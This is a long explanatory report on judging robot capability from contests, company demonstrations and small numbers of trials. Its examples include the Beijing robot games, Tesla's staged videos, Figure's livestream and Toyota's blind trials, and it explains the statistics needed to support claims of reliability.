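UniX AI's robot was one of the finishers, though it moved more slowly than a human firefighter. It needed two attempts to line up its hand with the target when using the extinguisher. The team had programmed it to make up to three attempts and to stop once it detected white smoke. This design is sensible because the robot checks whether each attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed about 94% of the time. But rain on a camera could spoil all three, and the robot would stop too early if it misidentified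 something else as white smoke.

The Tiangong team completed only one of the three tasks. It comes from the same Beijing centre as Tiangong Ultra, which broke the sprint record ten days later. The centre evidently has plenty of money, engineers and good motors, so its result suggests that success in running is little guarantee of success at work.

The event did not show how much the robots could do alone. Some team members wore virtual-reality headsets and adjusted their robots remotely shortly before the runs, and such headsets can also let an operator guide a robot's movements in real time. Without knowing how each finisher was controlled, we cannot count all three finishes as autonomous. Some of the robots also had wheels instead of feet, which is reasonable on level ground but means the event did not always test humanoids in the usual sense.

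### Hotels, restaurants and homes

The firefighting event was one of 21 work events in 2026, spread across nine kinds of setting. In a mock hotel, more than ten teams had 30 minutes to move luggage of different sizes, restock rooms and make beds. Judges counted completed tasks and collisions, and considered how smoothly the robot worked. In the restaurant event, a robot had to pick up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turn the dial to five minutes. It lost points if the time was off by more than a minute, and could also lose points for spilling too much of a drink.

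A tolerance of one minute in five is wide, although it usually wouldn't ruin a snack. The organisers set other tasks that required more precision. Robotic hands had to weigh powder, connect flexible cables and pick up beans with tweezers.

Zhang and colleagues report that the company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events with fully autonomous robots. In the home event, its robot worked for more than 20 minutes, and any interruption affected the score. The robots had to tidy objects, handle clothes, respond to new instructions and then return to the interrupted task. This is a harder test of autonomy than following a mapped road, and Galbot's results are probably the best evidence from the games that robots can do useful sequences of work without an operator.

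A medal shows only that Galbot's robots scored more than the others. A hotel or restaurant would want to know how many of the tasks the robot completed, how long each took and how often someone had to step in. It would also want the robot to do the same work the next day with different guests' luggage.

### Why running improved faster than work

A running robot repeats nearly the same movement throughout a race. Even at two metres per step, a half-marathon takes more than 10,000 steps. Engineers can train the robot on that movement millions of times in simulation, and a small improvement in each step improves the overall result. The firefighting robots had to perform about eight different actions, most of them only once, and a failure in any of them could ruin the attempt. They also had to handle valves and an extinguisher, for which simulated training is less useful.

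Engineers could also build robots specifically for racing. Honor gave its robot a liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of elite runners. The Beijing centre made Tiangong Ultra lighter and more streamlined for the track. A robot designed to do housework can't specialise in one movement to the same extent.

Observers disagree about how much of the improvement came from better software. Zhou wrote that the half-marathon was really a software contest, because many teams used the same few robots. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thought the result reflected Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any major scientific advance. The top three finishes support Fern's view, since all three robots were the same Honor model. But a Tiangong Ultra improved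 from 2 hours and 40 minutes to 1 hour and 15 minutes, and one of its engineers credited better control, communication and perception. The team had also upgraded its hardware, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of hardware and software.

According to Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, a model trained on enough data can succeed at a work task almost every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Wang called this the biggest bottleneck for humanoid robots. He would consider it a breakthrough if a robot could complete about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple instructions, and he expects this to happen in two to ten years. Even that robot would fail at about one task in five, which would be tolerable for tidying a room but not for closing a gas valve.

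However, the difference in progress is partly due to how the events are measured. Race times reflect every small gain in speed, but a count of finished runs doesn't change until a robot completes the last step. The organisers also made the work events harder in 2026, so the two years' results would not be comparable even if every score were public. Robots may have become much better at handling objects in that year without the games showing it. The results are firmer evidence of what robots could do in August 2026, when the best humanoids could outrun any person on a track but most of those that tried the firefighting course could not finish it.

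### Whether the failures are useful

Zhao Weidong, deputy director of the organising committee's office, said that many of the simulated jobs were at an early stage but an important source of data. Jin Chenran of the Tiangong team said that every real failure was valuable because engineers could investigate why the robot had not recognised an object or had chosen the wrong path, and use what they learned to improve their algorithms and train their models.

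This argument is convincing but incomplete. A rainy fire station exposes faults that would not appear in a laboratory, as the Bonn team discovered in Abu Dhabi. But a failure produces useful data only if the robot recorded what happened and the engineers can find the cause. Other teams benefit only if the team publishes what it learned. The joint report on the MIT–Cornell collision helped people outside both teams because it traced the mistakes step by step. The explanations from Beijing are much less specific. "Balance control" and "target recognition" name the part of the system that failed but don't identify the fault.

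The races may also have practical value. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on Honor's winning team, said that the team's work on structural reliability and liquid cooling could be useful in industry. The cooling claim is plausible, because overheated motors stopped several robots at the 2015 DARPA finals. Running at high power for 50 minutes is a serious test of motors and joints, whether or not robots need to run.

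Liu Weiliang, deputy head of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, argued that a completed task was effectively a trial in a real setting and that performance at the games "provides evidence of commercial viability". Liu noted that the organisers had surveyed businesses before designing the events, so the tasks do resemble real jobs. But completing a task doesn't show how much the robot costs or how many staff it needs, and a half-hour run is weak evidence of how often it would fail over a month.

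Liu Shaoshan, who directs an embodied intelligence centre in Shenzhen, similarly told Global Times that a robot able to run 100 metres in under ten seconds might not be able to work reliably in a factory for eight hours. In the same article, Li Jian, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that many humanoids were still used mainly for competitions and demonstrations, and needed to become cheaper and sturdier. Fern doubted that winning a half-marathon would translate easily into productivity or profit. Liu and Li were speaking to a state newspaper, so the doubts are evidently not confined to foreign observers.

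The distinction matters because the contests can directly influence purchases. Before the 2026 half-marathon, the organisers promised the winning team industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan. Another official, Jiang Guangzhi, expected many of the games' rules to become technical standards. Standards based on finishing times and medals would favour robots that do well once. Standards that required repeated runs in changing conditions and a record of every intervention would serve buyers better.

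## Company demonstrations and the selection of successful runs

At the Beijing games, organisers set the tasks and spectators saw robots fall. A company that films its own robot chooses the task, the room and the take that the public sees, so it can give a false impression without faking anything.

### How one good take can mislead

If a robot completes a task 30% of the time and a film crew records ten independent takes, the probability that every take fails is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The crew therefore has about a 97% chance of recording at least one successful run. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

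| Success rate | 1 take | 3 takes | 10 takes | 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 22% | 57% | 98% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 56% | 56% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In 2026, the Californian humanoid robot company Figure reported success rates of about 8% and 56% for two versions of its household software. With 50 takes, it could almost certainly have filmed a successful run with either version.

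If a company announces a single attempt in advance, a robot with a 90% success rate is three times as likely to succeed as one with a 30% rate, so a success is real evidence of reliability. If the company instead films up to ten takes and releases only a successful one, without reporting the others, the better robot is only about 3% more likely to yield a video. This calculation assumes that the takes are independent, but staff can move a cup or change the lighting after each failure.

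Editing clips together raises the chance of a clean video even more than repeating full takes. Suppose a task has five steps and the robot succeeds at each one 60% of the time. It will complete the whole task in 8% of attempts, and ten full takes give a 55% chance of at least one clean run. If the crew instead films each step ten times and joins the best clips, the chance of a complete video is more than 99.9%.

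Epoch AI's survey of robot capabilities gives examples of several other ways to make a robot look more capable than it is. A video from the company SkildAI showed a robot putting earphones into their case, but the playback speed varied, which made it hard to tell how slow the robot was. Some bedroom-tidying videos run at up to ten times normal speed. A robot at Berkeley positioned planks for a simple IKEA shelf, but a person drove all the screws and the last plank had purpose-built handles. Neo, a humanoid robot made by the company 1X, did not appear to be acting autonomously in a video of it watering plants.

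Viewers find it especially hard to tell whether a robot has trained on the objects in a video. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which led Epoch AI to suspect that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The robot may therefore be able to use keys only in those two locks, although a viewer would naturally conclude that it can use keys in general.

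### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Tesla stated in on-screen text that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the car had driven through streets and along a highway and then found a parking space with "no human input at all".

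The New York Times reported in 2021, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route beforehand and that a car had crashed during the shoot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of software for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, confirmed both claims under oath in July 2022. He was testifying in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018 while Autopilot was on.

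Elluswamy said his team had made the video at Musk's request, using a 3D map of a predetermined route. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park with no driver. When the lawyers asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, he answered, "It does not." According to the New York Times report, Tesla had not disclosed the mapped route or the crash.

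Two days after the Reuters report, Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) used internal emails to report that Musk had overseen the video and dictated its opening text. In one email, which Carsales quoted, he told the team it was "fine to hardcode" parts of the drive because Tesla would replace them with production code in a later update. He also wrote that he would tell the world what the car "will" be able to do, not what it could do on delivery. But The Drive pointed out that the text he dictated was in the present tense.

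Tesla, Musk and Elluswamy did not respond to Reuters. In his testimony, Elluswamy defended the video as an attempt "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and its website says the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

Elluswamy's defence would be reasonable if the video had included that explanation. His reported testimony does not suggest that anyone steered during the published take, so the on-screen text may have been literally true of that drive. It was still misleading about the cars Tesla sold, which had neither the same software nor a special map of their owners' routes. Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer for Huang's widow, called it "obviously misleading" to show the video without a disclaimer.

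Ten months before the video, Musk told Fortune (2015) that "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," adding that software for sale had to work on millions of different roads in all weathers. More than six years after the video, Carsales noted that Tesla had still not delivered everything the video showed.

### The robots at Tesla's 2024 party

A company can't hide failed takes at a live event, but it can still hide the fact that a person is operating the robot. At a Tesla launch in Burbank, California, on 10 October 2024, Musk told the audience that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, was "not a canned video" and would walk among them and serve drinks, PC Gamer reported. He said Optimus would be able to babysit children, mow the lawn and fetch groceries, and might eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000. The robots then poured drinks, talked to guests and played rock, paper, scissors.

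Some guests soon wrote online that the robots had help. In one video, a robot tending the bar said a human was assisting it. Five days after the event, people familiar with the preparations told Bloomberg that Tesla employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, 2024). The robots had walked without remote control. One of these people said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. Musk did not mention the remote operators in his webcast remarks.

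Tesla did not immediately comment. The next day, Milan Kovac, an engineer on the Optimus project, wrote on X that "of course" the robots had been "human assisted to some extent" to show the company's vision of the future, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). Tesla then posted a video of Optimus walking around one of its buildings, with text saying the robot could explore unfamiliar spaces autonomously. Kovac's phrase "to some extent" does not specify how much of the robots' conversation and drink service people controlled.

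Professional investors reacted very differently. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that the robot was potentially much closer to reality than people had previously thought. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management admitted that he had been "fooled", but still thought the event offered a glimpse of the robots' potential. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley concluded that the event had mainly demonstrated "degrees of freedom and agility", meaning how well the robot's body could move. Many other guests did not feel misled, according to TechSpot, and one said it was easy to tell which robots had operators.

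Jonas's interpretation fits the evidence best. A remotely controlled robot that pours a drink in a crowded room has good hands and adequate balance, which are real achievements. But the demonstration provides almost no evidence that the robot could babysit, because babysitting takes judgement, and the operators were supplying that.

Doubts about Optimus have continued. Musk said in October 2025 that a video of the robot practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement. That December, an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported speculation that the robot was copying a remote operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Nobody has established what happened, and Tesla did not immediately respond to questions. Tesla's earlier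 silence about remote control makes its claims of autonomy harder to believe, even when they are true.

### An uncut hour and a 200-hour livestream

Figure has disclosed more, including an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt. The robot moved cardboard boxes quickly, flattened plastic mailers and turned packages so that a scanner could read their labels. It sometimes struggled but recovered without any long failures. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports an average time of 4.05 seconds per package, with about 95% of labels facing the right way, up from about 70% before a software update.

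At about four seconds a package, the robot would handle about 890 packages an hour and get about 44 labels wrong. Epoch AI estimated that the robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker. If both figures are right, an average worker sorts about one package a second, which seems very fast, so the comparison with human speed is doubtful.

A long uncut video is good evidence about frequent mistakes but weaker evidence about rare breakdowns, because a company can choose which hour to show. Choosing the best of several hours would not have helped Figure much with the labels. If the true rate had still been 70% and each package were independent, the rate over 890 packages would almost never have differed from 70% by more than five percentage points. But if the robot jammed once an hour on average, 37% of hours would have no jams, and a company that filmed five separate hours would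 have a 90% chance of getting at least one hour without a jam.

In May 2026, Figure went further and streamed its robots live as they sorted packages at its headquarters in San Jose. It had planned to run for eight hours, but the stream passed 200 hours, and the robots sorted about 249,560 packages, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). That is about one package every three seconds. The robots worked in shifts, so if three shared the time equally, each worked for about 67 hours. The result is therefore better evidence that the sorting station can run for 200 hours than that any one robot can.

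After the first day of the livestream, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed that the robots had sorted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures", according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. Adcock may have meant only that the robots had not stopped working. A warehouse would also count packages that the scanner could not read as failures. Even if the robots had turned 99% of the labels the right way, they would have got about 2,500 wrong over the whole stream.

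TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported that some viewers also doubted the robots were autonomous. Figure said nobody was controlling them remotely. Footage of the robots cannot settle the question, but an outside observer with access to the control room and the network could. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* noted that the results came from Figure, not an independent audit, and that buyers would want to see the same performance in a real warehouse, with data on safety, uptime and cost.

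The livestream is still much stronger evidence than a short clip. Figure could decide when to start and stop the stream, but it could not cut out a mistake that viewers had already seen.

### Household robots with published success rates

Physical Intelligence's videos are easier to interpret because the company has published success rates for many of its household tasks. Its robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. On a set of difficult challenges called the Robot Olympics, which included using a key, their average success rate was about 52%. For most of these challenges, the company had collected less than nine hours of task-specific training data.

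The published average implies that the robot succeeded at a typical Olympic task just over half the time, so three takes would have yielded at least one clean run about 89% of the time. A viewer who saw only the key video might have guessed that the robot nearly always succeeded. The robots were also slow, taking at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

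Figure published a similar result in September 2026. It tested its Figure 03 robot, running new Helix 2.5 software, in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no training data. The robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, and Figure counted an attempt as successful only if the robot finished the whole task. It succeeded 56% of the time. Without the new pretraining on recordings of people's everyday activities, the same system succeeded 8% of the time according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), or 9% according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026).

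This comparison is convincing evidence that the pretraining helped, because Figure changed nothing else. The 56% success rate is harder to interpret because Figure rented the homes, chose the tasks and judged the results, and neither Fox nor Koetsier gives the number of attempts. If each of the three chores had an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would finish all three in about 18% of homes. That is too unreliable for most customers but remarkable for a robot in an unfamiliar house. Figure deserves credit for publishing a number less flattering than the videos.

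### Robots at work and the help they get

Figure's longest factory deployment was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the older Figure 02 robot worked daily ten-hour shifts for 11 months, running for more than 1,250 hours and loading more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. But ten hours every weekday for 11 months is about 2,400 hours, so the robot either ran for only about half of its shifts or did not work full shifts throughout.

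Sacra mentions that Figure used reliability lessons about the electronics in the robot's forearms and wrists to redesign the next model, but it does not report how often people had to intervene. BMW now has 40 of the newer robots at the plant. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes such deployments, including those of Agility Robotics and UBTech, as closer to targeted pilots than to broad use.

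DYNA Robotics has published more about human help. Before the commercial towel-folding work described earlier, it reported a 24-hour run in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, with about five failures in total. In the commercial deployment, 99% of the 200,000 towels were acceptable, so about 2,000 were not. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots needed remote control in many unusual situations, but the company did not say what share of their working time this took up.

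A buyer cannot work out the cost of a robot without knowing how much of the time a remote operator has to help it. If each robot needs help 5% of the time, one operator might look after as many as 20, provided that no two need help at once. At 50%, one operator could look after only two.

### Epoch AI's five levels

Epoch AI's survey, published in March 2026, is a useful attempt to judge robots from such mixed evidence. It covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, the researchers defined what a robot would have to do, looked for the best robot of any shape, and assessed its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. They assigned each task to one of five levels based on this assessment.

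| Level | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
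| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots have proven economic value and meet safety and quality standards | Picking varied items, underwater navigation |

Under these definitions, a company cannot get full credit for an easier version of a task. Cooking includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a robot that can grill meat after a person has prepared it earns little credit. Package sorting reached only the third level, despite Figure's hour of uncut footage, because Epoch AI knew of no real-world deployment. Figure's later livestream would not change that rating, since the company ran it at its own headquarters.

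The upper levels rely more on inference. Epoch AI found no official reliability figures for its main example of an underwater vehicle, but concluded from several years of commercial use that reliability must be well above 99%. Long use is good evidence that a robot is worth its cost but a poor way to estimate its success rate, because customers may keep using a less reliable robot if failures cost them little, as Amazon did with its warehouse robots.

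Epoch AI's main finding was that companies rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects, places or tasks. It advised readers not to assume transfer unless a company explicitly shows it. Among the household tasks, only laundry and tidying had reasonable evidence of transfer, mostly from Physical Intelligence. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot supports the advice. It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 training demonstrations, but only 40% on a messier version after 3,000.

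When Epoch AI published its survey, it had seen no evidence that Figure's robot could tidy in a new place. Figure's later test in 30 homes strengthens the evidence that robots can do common chores in unfamiliar places, but a 56% success rate is still far below what a household would need.

### What demonstrations are good for

A single genuine success refutes the claim that no robot can do a task. Viewers don't need a success rate to learn from Physical Intelligence's video that a robot can unlock a door with a key. Researchers can then study how the robot did it, and other companies know that the problem is worth working on. The Robot Olympics worked this way, since its published challenges gave a company something specific to attempt and report.

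Demonstrations also help companies raise money for research that may take years to pay off. Nancy Tengler, chief executive of an investment firm, wrote after the 2024 party that Optimus "stole the show". Investors have to fund a product's development before it is finished, and a prototype is better evidence than a slide presentation. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for its robots, which depends on people believing that today's partial successes will lead to reliable robots.

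Audiences usually assume that a robot can do more than it demonstrated. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that people who see a humanoid dance or run subconsciously assume that it can also climb and throw. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, another research firm, said that such systems fail quickly on tasks they are not well trained for. Videos are much more useful to investors who want to know whether a robot is possible than to buyers who want to know whether it will work in everyday use.

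Companies also have reason to stretch demonstrations into forecasts. *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*, an opinion newsletter from Prof G Media, cited Musk's forecast that Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by 2025 and that Tesla would be making them for other companies by 2026. It reported that none were yet doing meaningful work in the factories. Like the DARPA driving contests, company demonstrations are a poor guide to when robots will be ready for deployment.

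### What a viewer needs to know

A company could make almost any robot video far more informative by adding five facts, all of which its engineers already know.

| Disclosure | What the company should state | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The number of takes, including abandoned ones, and how the company chose the one shown | Tesla's 2016 test runs |
| Interventions | Every time a person took over, moved an object or restarted the robot | The drivers who took control in those runs |
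| Speed | The playback speed, every cut, and the time a person would need | SkildAI's earphone video |
| Control mode | Which actions the robot chose and which a person controlled | Optimus serving drinks |
| Novelty of the setting | Whether the robot had trained in that place or with those objects, and what staff prepared | Physical Intelligence's locks |

The numbers of attempts and human interventions matter most for judging reliability, because together they show how often the robot succeeded and how much help it needed. For a household robot, it matters just as much whether the setting was new to the robot, since every customer's home differs from the laboratory.

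Companies that honestly publish their success rates are at a disadvantage. A robot with a published success rate of 56% can look worse than a rival's robot in a single perfect clip, even if the rival needed 50 takes. Viewers can reduce this disadvantage by treating a missing success rate as a bad sign. Buyers can go further and insist on watching the robot work in their own building, with their own objects. Whether a robot is autonomous or remote-controlled is the hardest thing to check from outside, but the organisers of the Beijing half-marathon classified every robot this way, so it is practical to do.

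A company can disclose the conditions of a demonstration in a few lines of text. Tesla's 2016 video already opened with that much text, and Tesla could have used it to tell viewers that the car was following a route mapped in advance, that it used software customers could not yet buy, and that drivers had taken over in earlier attempts.

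## How much a small number of runs can prove about reliability

Even if a company disclosed every take, ten attempts would be weak evidence about the next thousand. Contests have the same problem, since each team at the 2015 DARPA finals had only two runs. Fairly simple mathematics shows how many runs a claim about reliability needs.

### Confidence intervals

Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 runs. The best estimate of its success rate is 63/70, or 90%, but a robot with a true rate of 85% or 94% could easily have produced the same result. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with what happened. Calculating the usual 95% interval takes two steps:

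1. Find the lowest true rate at which the robot would still have a 2.5% chance of 63 or more successes. This is about 80%.
2. Find the highest true rate at which it would still have a 2.5% chance of 63 or fewer. This is about 96%.

The interval therefore runs from roughly 80% to 96%. If many testers repeated the experiment and calculated their intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

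Three of the twelve teams in Beijing's firefighting event finished on one day. That result supports little more than an estimated success rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 57%. Each team had a different robot, so the interval describes the teams as a group, not any one robot.

More runs narrow the interval, but only slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

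| Runs | 95% interval if half succeed | 95% interval if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 78% to 97% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 88% to 92% |

NVIDIA, which makes chips and robot simulators, warns developers that a single success rate, such as nine successes in ten runs, is almost no guide to how confident they should be. A robot with that record could have a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to almost half.

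### When nothing has failed yet

A robot that succeeds in every run has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true failure rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

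Thirty runs without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure increases the number of runs needed by more than half, to about 470 for the 1% claim.

Long tasks need very reliable steps. A robot that completes each of 50 independent steps 99% of the time will complete the whole task about 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). To complete the whole task 95% of the time, it would have to complete each step about 99.9% of the time.

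Testing one such step separately would take about 3,000 clean attempts. Testing the whole task takes only 59 clean runs, because each run includes all 50 steps. But full runs are slow, and a failure at step three leaves the other 47 untested.

### Deaths on the road

The rule of three shows why rare harms are hard to rule out. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The rule gives 300 million miles for a rate of exactly one death per 100 million miles, so RAND's figure implies a slightly higher rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

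This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% either way requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 9 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) put the distance needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. They called this "an impossible proposition" for companies trying to demonstrate safety before release, and concluded that developers would need new ways to demonstrate safety and that regulations would have to adapt. Waymo's cars have since driven 271 million miles without a driver, but mostly after the company had opened its service to the public.

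Peter Bishop of Adelard, a safety consultancy, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require fewer miles of driving. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could cover that in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. The approach is sensible, and later studies of robotaxis relied mainly on crashes and injuries. But it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more deadly than a person's. Cruise's robotaxi made its crash worse by dragging the pedestrian afterwards, and a crash count would have recorded that as one event.

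### What the calculations assume

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the conditions and the system stay the same. Contests usually violate all three assumptions.

Runs are not independent if one problem affects several of them, as the broken forearm of MIT's robot did at the 2015 finals. Suppose a team does ten runs a day for three days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians would divide the 30 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, which leaves the equivalent of about eight independent runs. If all 30 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 31%, compared with just under 10% if the runs were independent.

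Conditions also change between runs. DARPA set a different surprise task on each day of the finals, and rain and changing light troubled the firefighting robots in Beijing. Some variation is useful, because success in both rain and sunshine is better evidence of reliability than success in sunshine alone. But a confidence interval applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test, so one calculated from runs in the contest's mock hotel does not apply to a hotel with darker corridors.

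Teams also change their robots between runs. IHMC's engineers fixed the bug that had made their robot fall on the stairs, and the robot climbed them the next day. The earlier fall is weak evidence about the repaired software's reliability, which leaves one successful climb to judge it by. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

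Ranking teams on their better run, as DARPA did, adds a further bias, much like choosing the best take for a video. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs.

### Toyota's blind trials

Robot-learning researchers have begun to take these problems seriously. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), is one of the most rigorous studies. It tests "large behavior models", neural networks that learn many tasks from human demonstrations. The researchers trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then tested whether this broad training helped a two-armed robot with particular tasks more than training on each task from scratch.

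The team ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. For each task and set of conditions, each model had 50 real attempts and usually 200 simulated ones. The testers did not know which model was controlling the robot. They ran every model on each scene in random order, restoring the scene between runs by matching the live camera picture to a reference image. This spread the effects of changing light and equipment wear fairly evenly across the models.

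Models trained broadly and then on the specific task did better overall than models trained from scratch, and needed only a fifth to a third as much task-specific data to reach the same performance. The advantage was clearest when conditions such as lighting, colours and camera positions changed. In simulation, the broadly trained models were significantly better on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on ten of 16 under changed ones. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, the model trained from scratch failed in all 50 attempts.

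The team made its tasks hard enough to aim for success rates of around 50%, because very easy or very difficult tasks don't show which of two models is better. The absolute success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the robots would perform in a kitchen.

Fifty attempts are many by the standards of the field, but they can only reveal large differences between models. When success rates are near 50%, a test with 50 runs per model has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points. With 200 runs per model, it can detect a difference of 14 points, but detecting a difference of five points would take almost 1,600. The TRI team warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The warning is well founded, since comparisons of robot arms typically use only 20 to 30 real trials.

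Inconsistent scoring also limits what a set of runs can prove. When the team checked its own scoring, a second group of people reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. With that much disagreement, even thousands of runs could not reliably establish a failure rate of 1% unless someone checked the verdicts more carefully.

The study also had problems that more runs could not have fixed. After testing, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. It did not repeat the real trials because of the cost, though a smaller simulated check suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions. The intervals also apply only to the particular networks the team tested, since training the same design again could produce a better or worse network.

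### When someone else runs the trial

The Toyota researchers tested their own models, although the testers did not know which model they were testing. RoboChallenge, a project of the robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face, offers outsiders testing on its own robots. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge* that, in their experience, the measured success rate of the same model on the same task with the same props could change from 0% to 100% depending on who placed the objects.

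Something about the set-up must have changed, because chance is a very poor explanation for a difference that large. If the true success rate were 50% and each measurement used ten runs, the probability of ten failures followed by ten successes would be about one in a million.

The researchers compared three groups of testers on two tasks: people who had collected the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only just read the instructions, and people who had built the models. The model builders got better results because they watched which positions worked and placed objects there more often, seemingly at random. The researchers call this the "sweet-spot effect". The newcomers' results were less stable because they sometimes chose favourable or unfavourable positions by accident. RoboChallenge now shows testers a reference picture over the live camera view, so that every model starts from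 nearly the same arrangement. Toyota's team used much the same method.

In RoboChallenge's first benchmark, each model had ten attempts at each of 30 table-top tasks, such as stacking bowls, watering a plant and making a vegetarian sandwich. The best was π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that RoboChallenge's staff had trained further on each task. It succeeded in about 43% of its 300 runs, while its predecessor, π0, succeeded in 28%. That overall difference is too large to be due to chance.

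The results for single tasks are much weaker evidence. The newer model turned on a light switch in four of ten attempts and the older one in one of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newer model also stacked bowls in all ten attempts, but by the exact version of the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

It folded a dishcloth in two of ten attempts, whereas Physical Intelligence reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts in its own tests. The robots, training and cloths all differed, so the gap does not mean that the company exaggerated. It does show that a success rate from one set-up is a poor guide to success in another.

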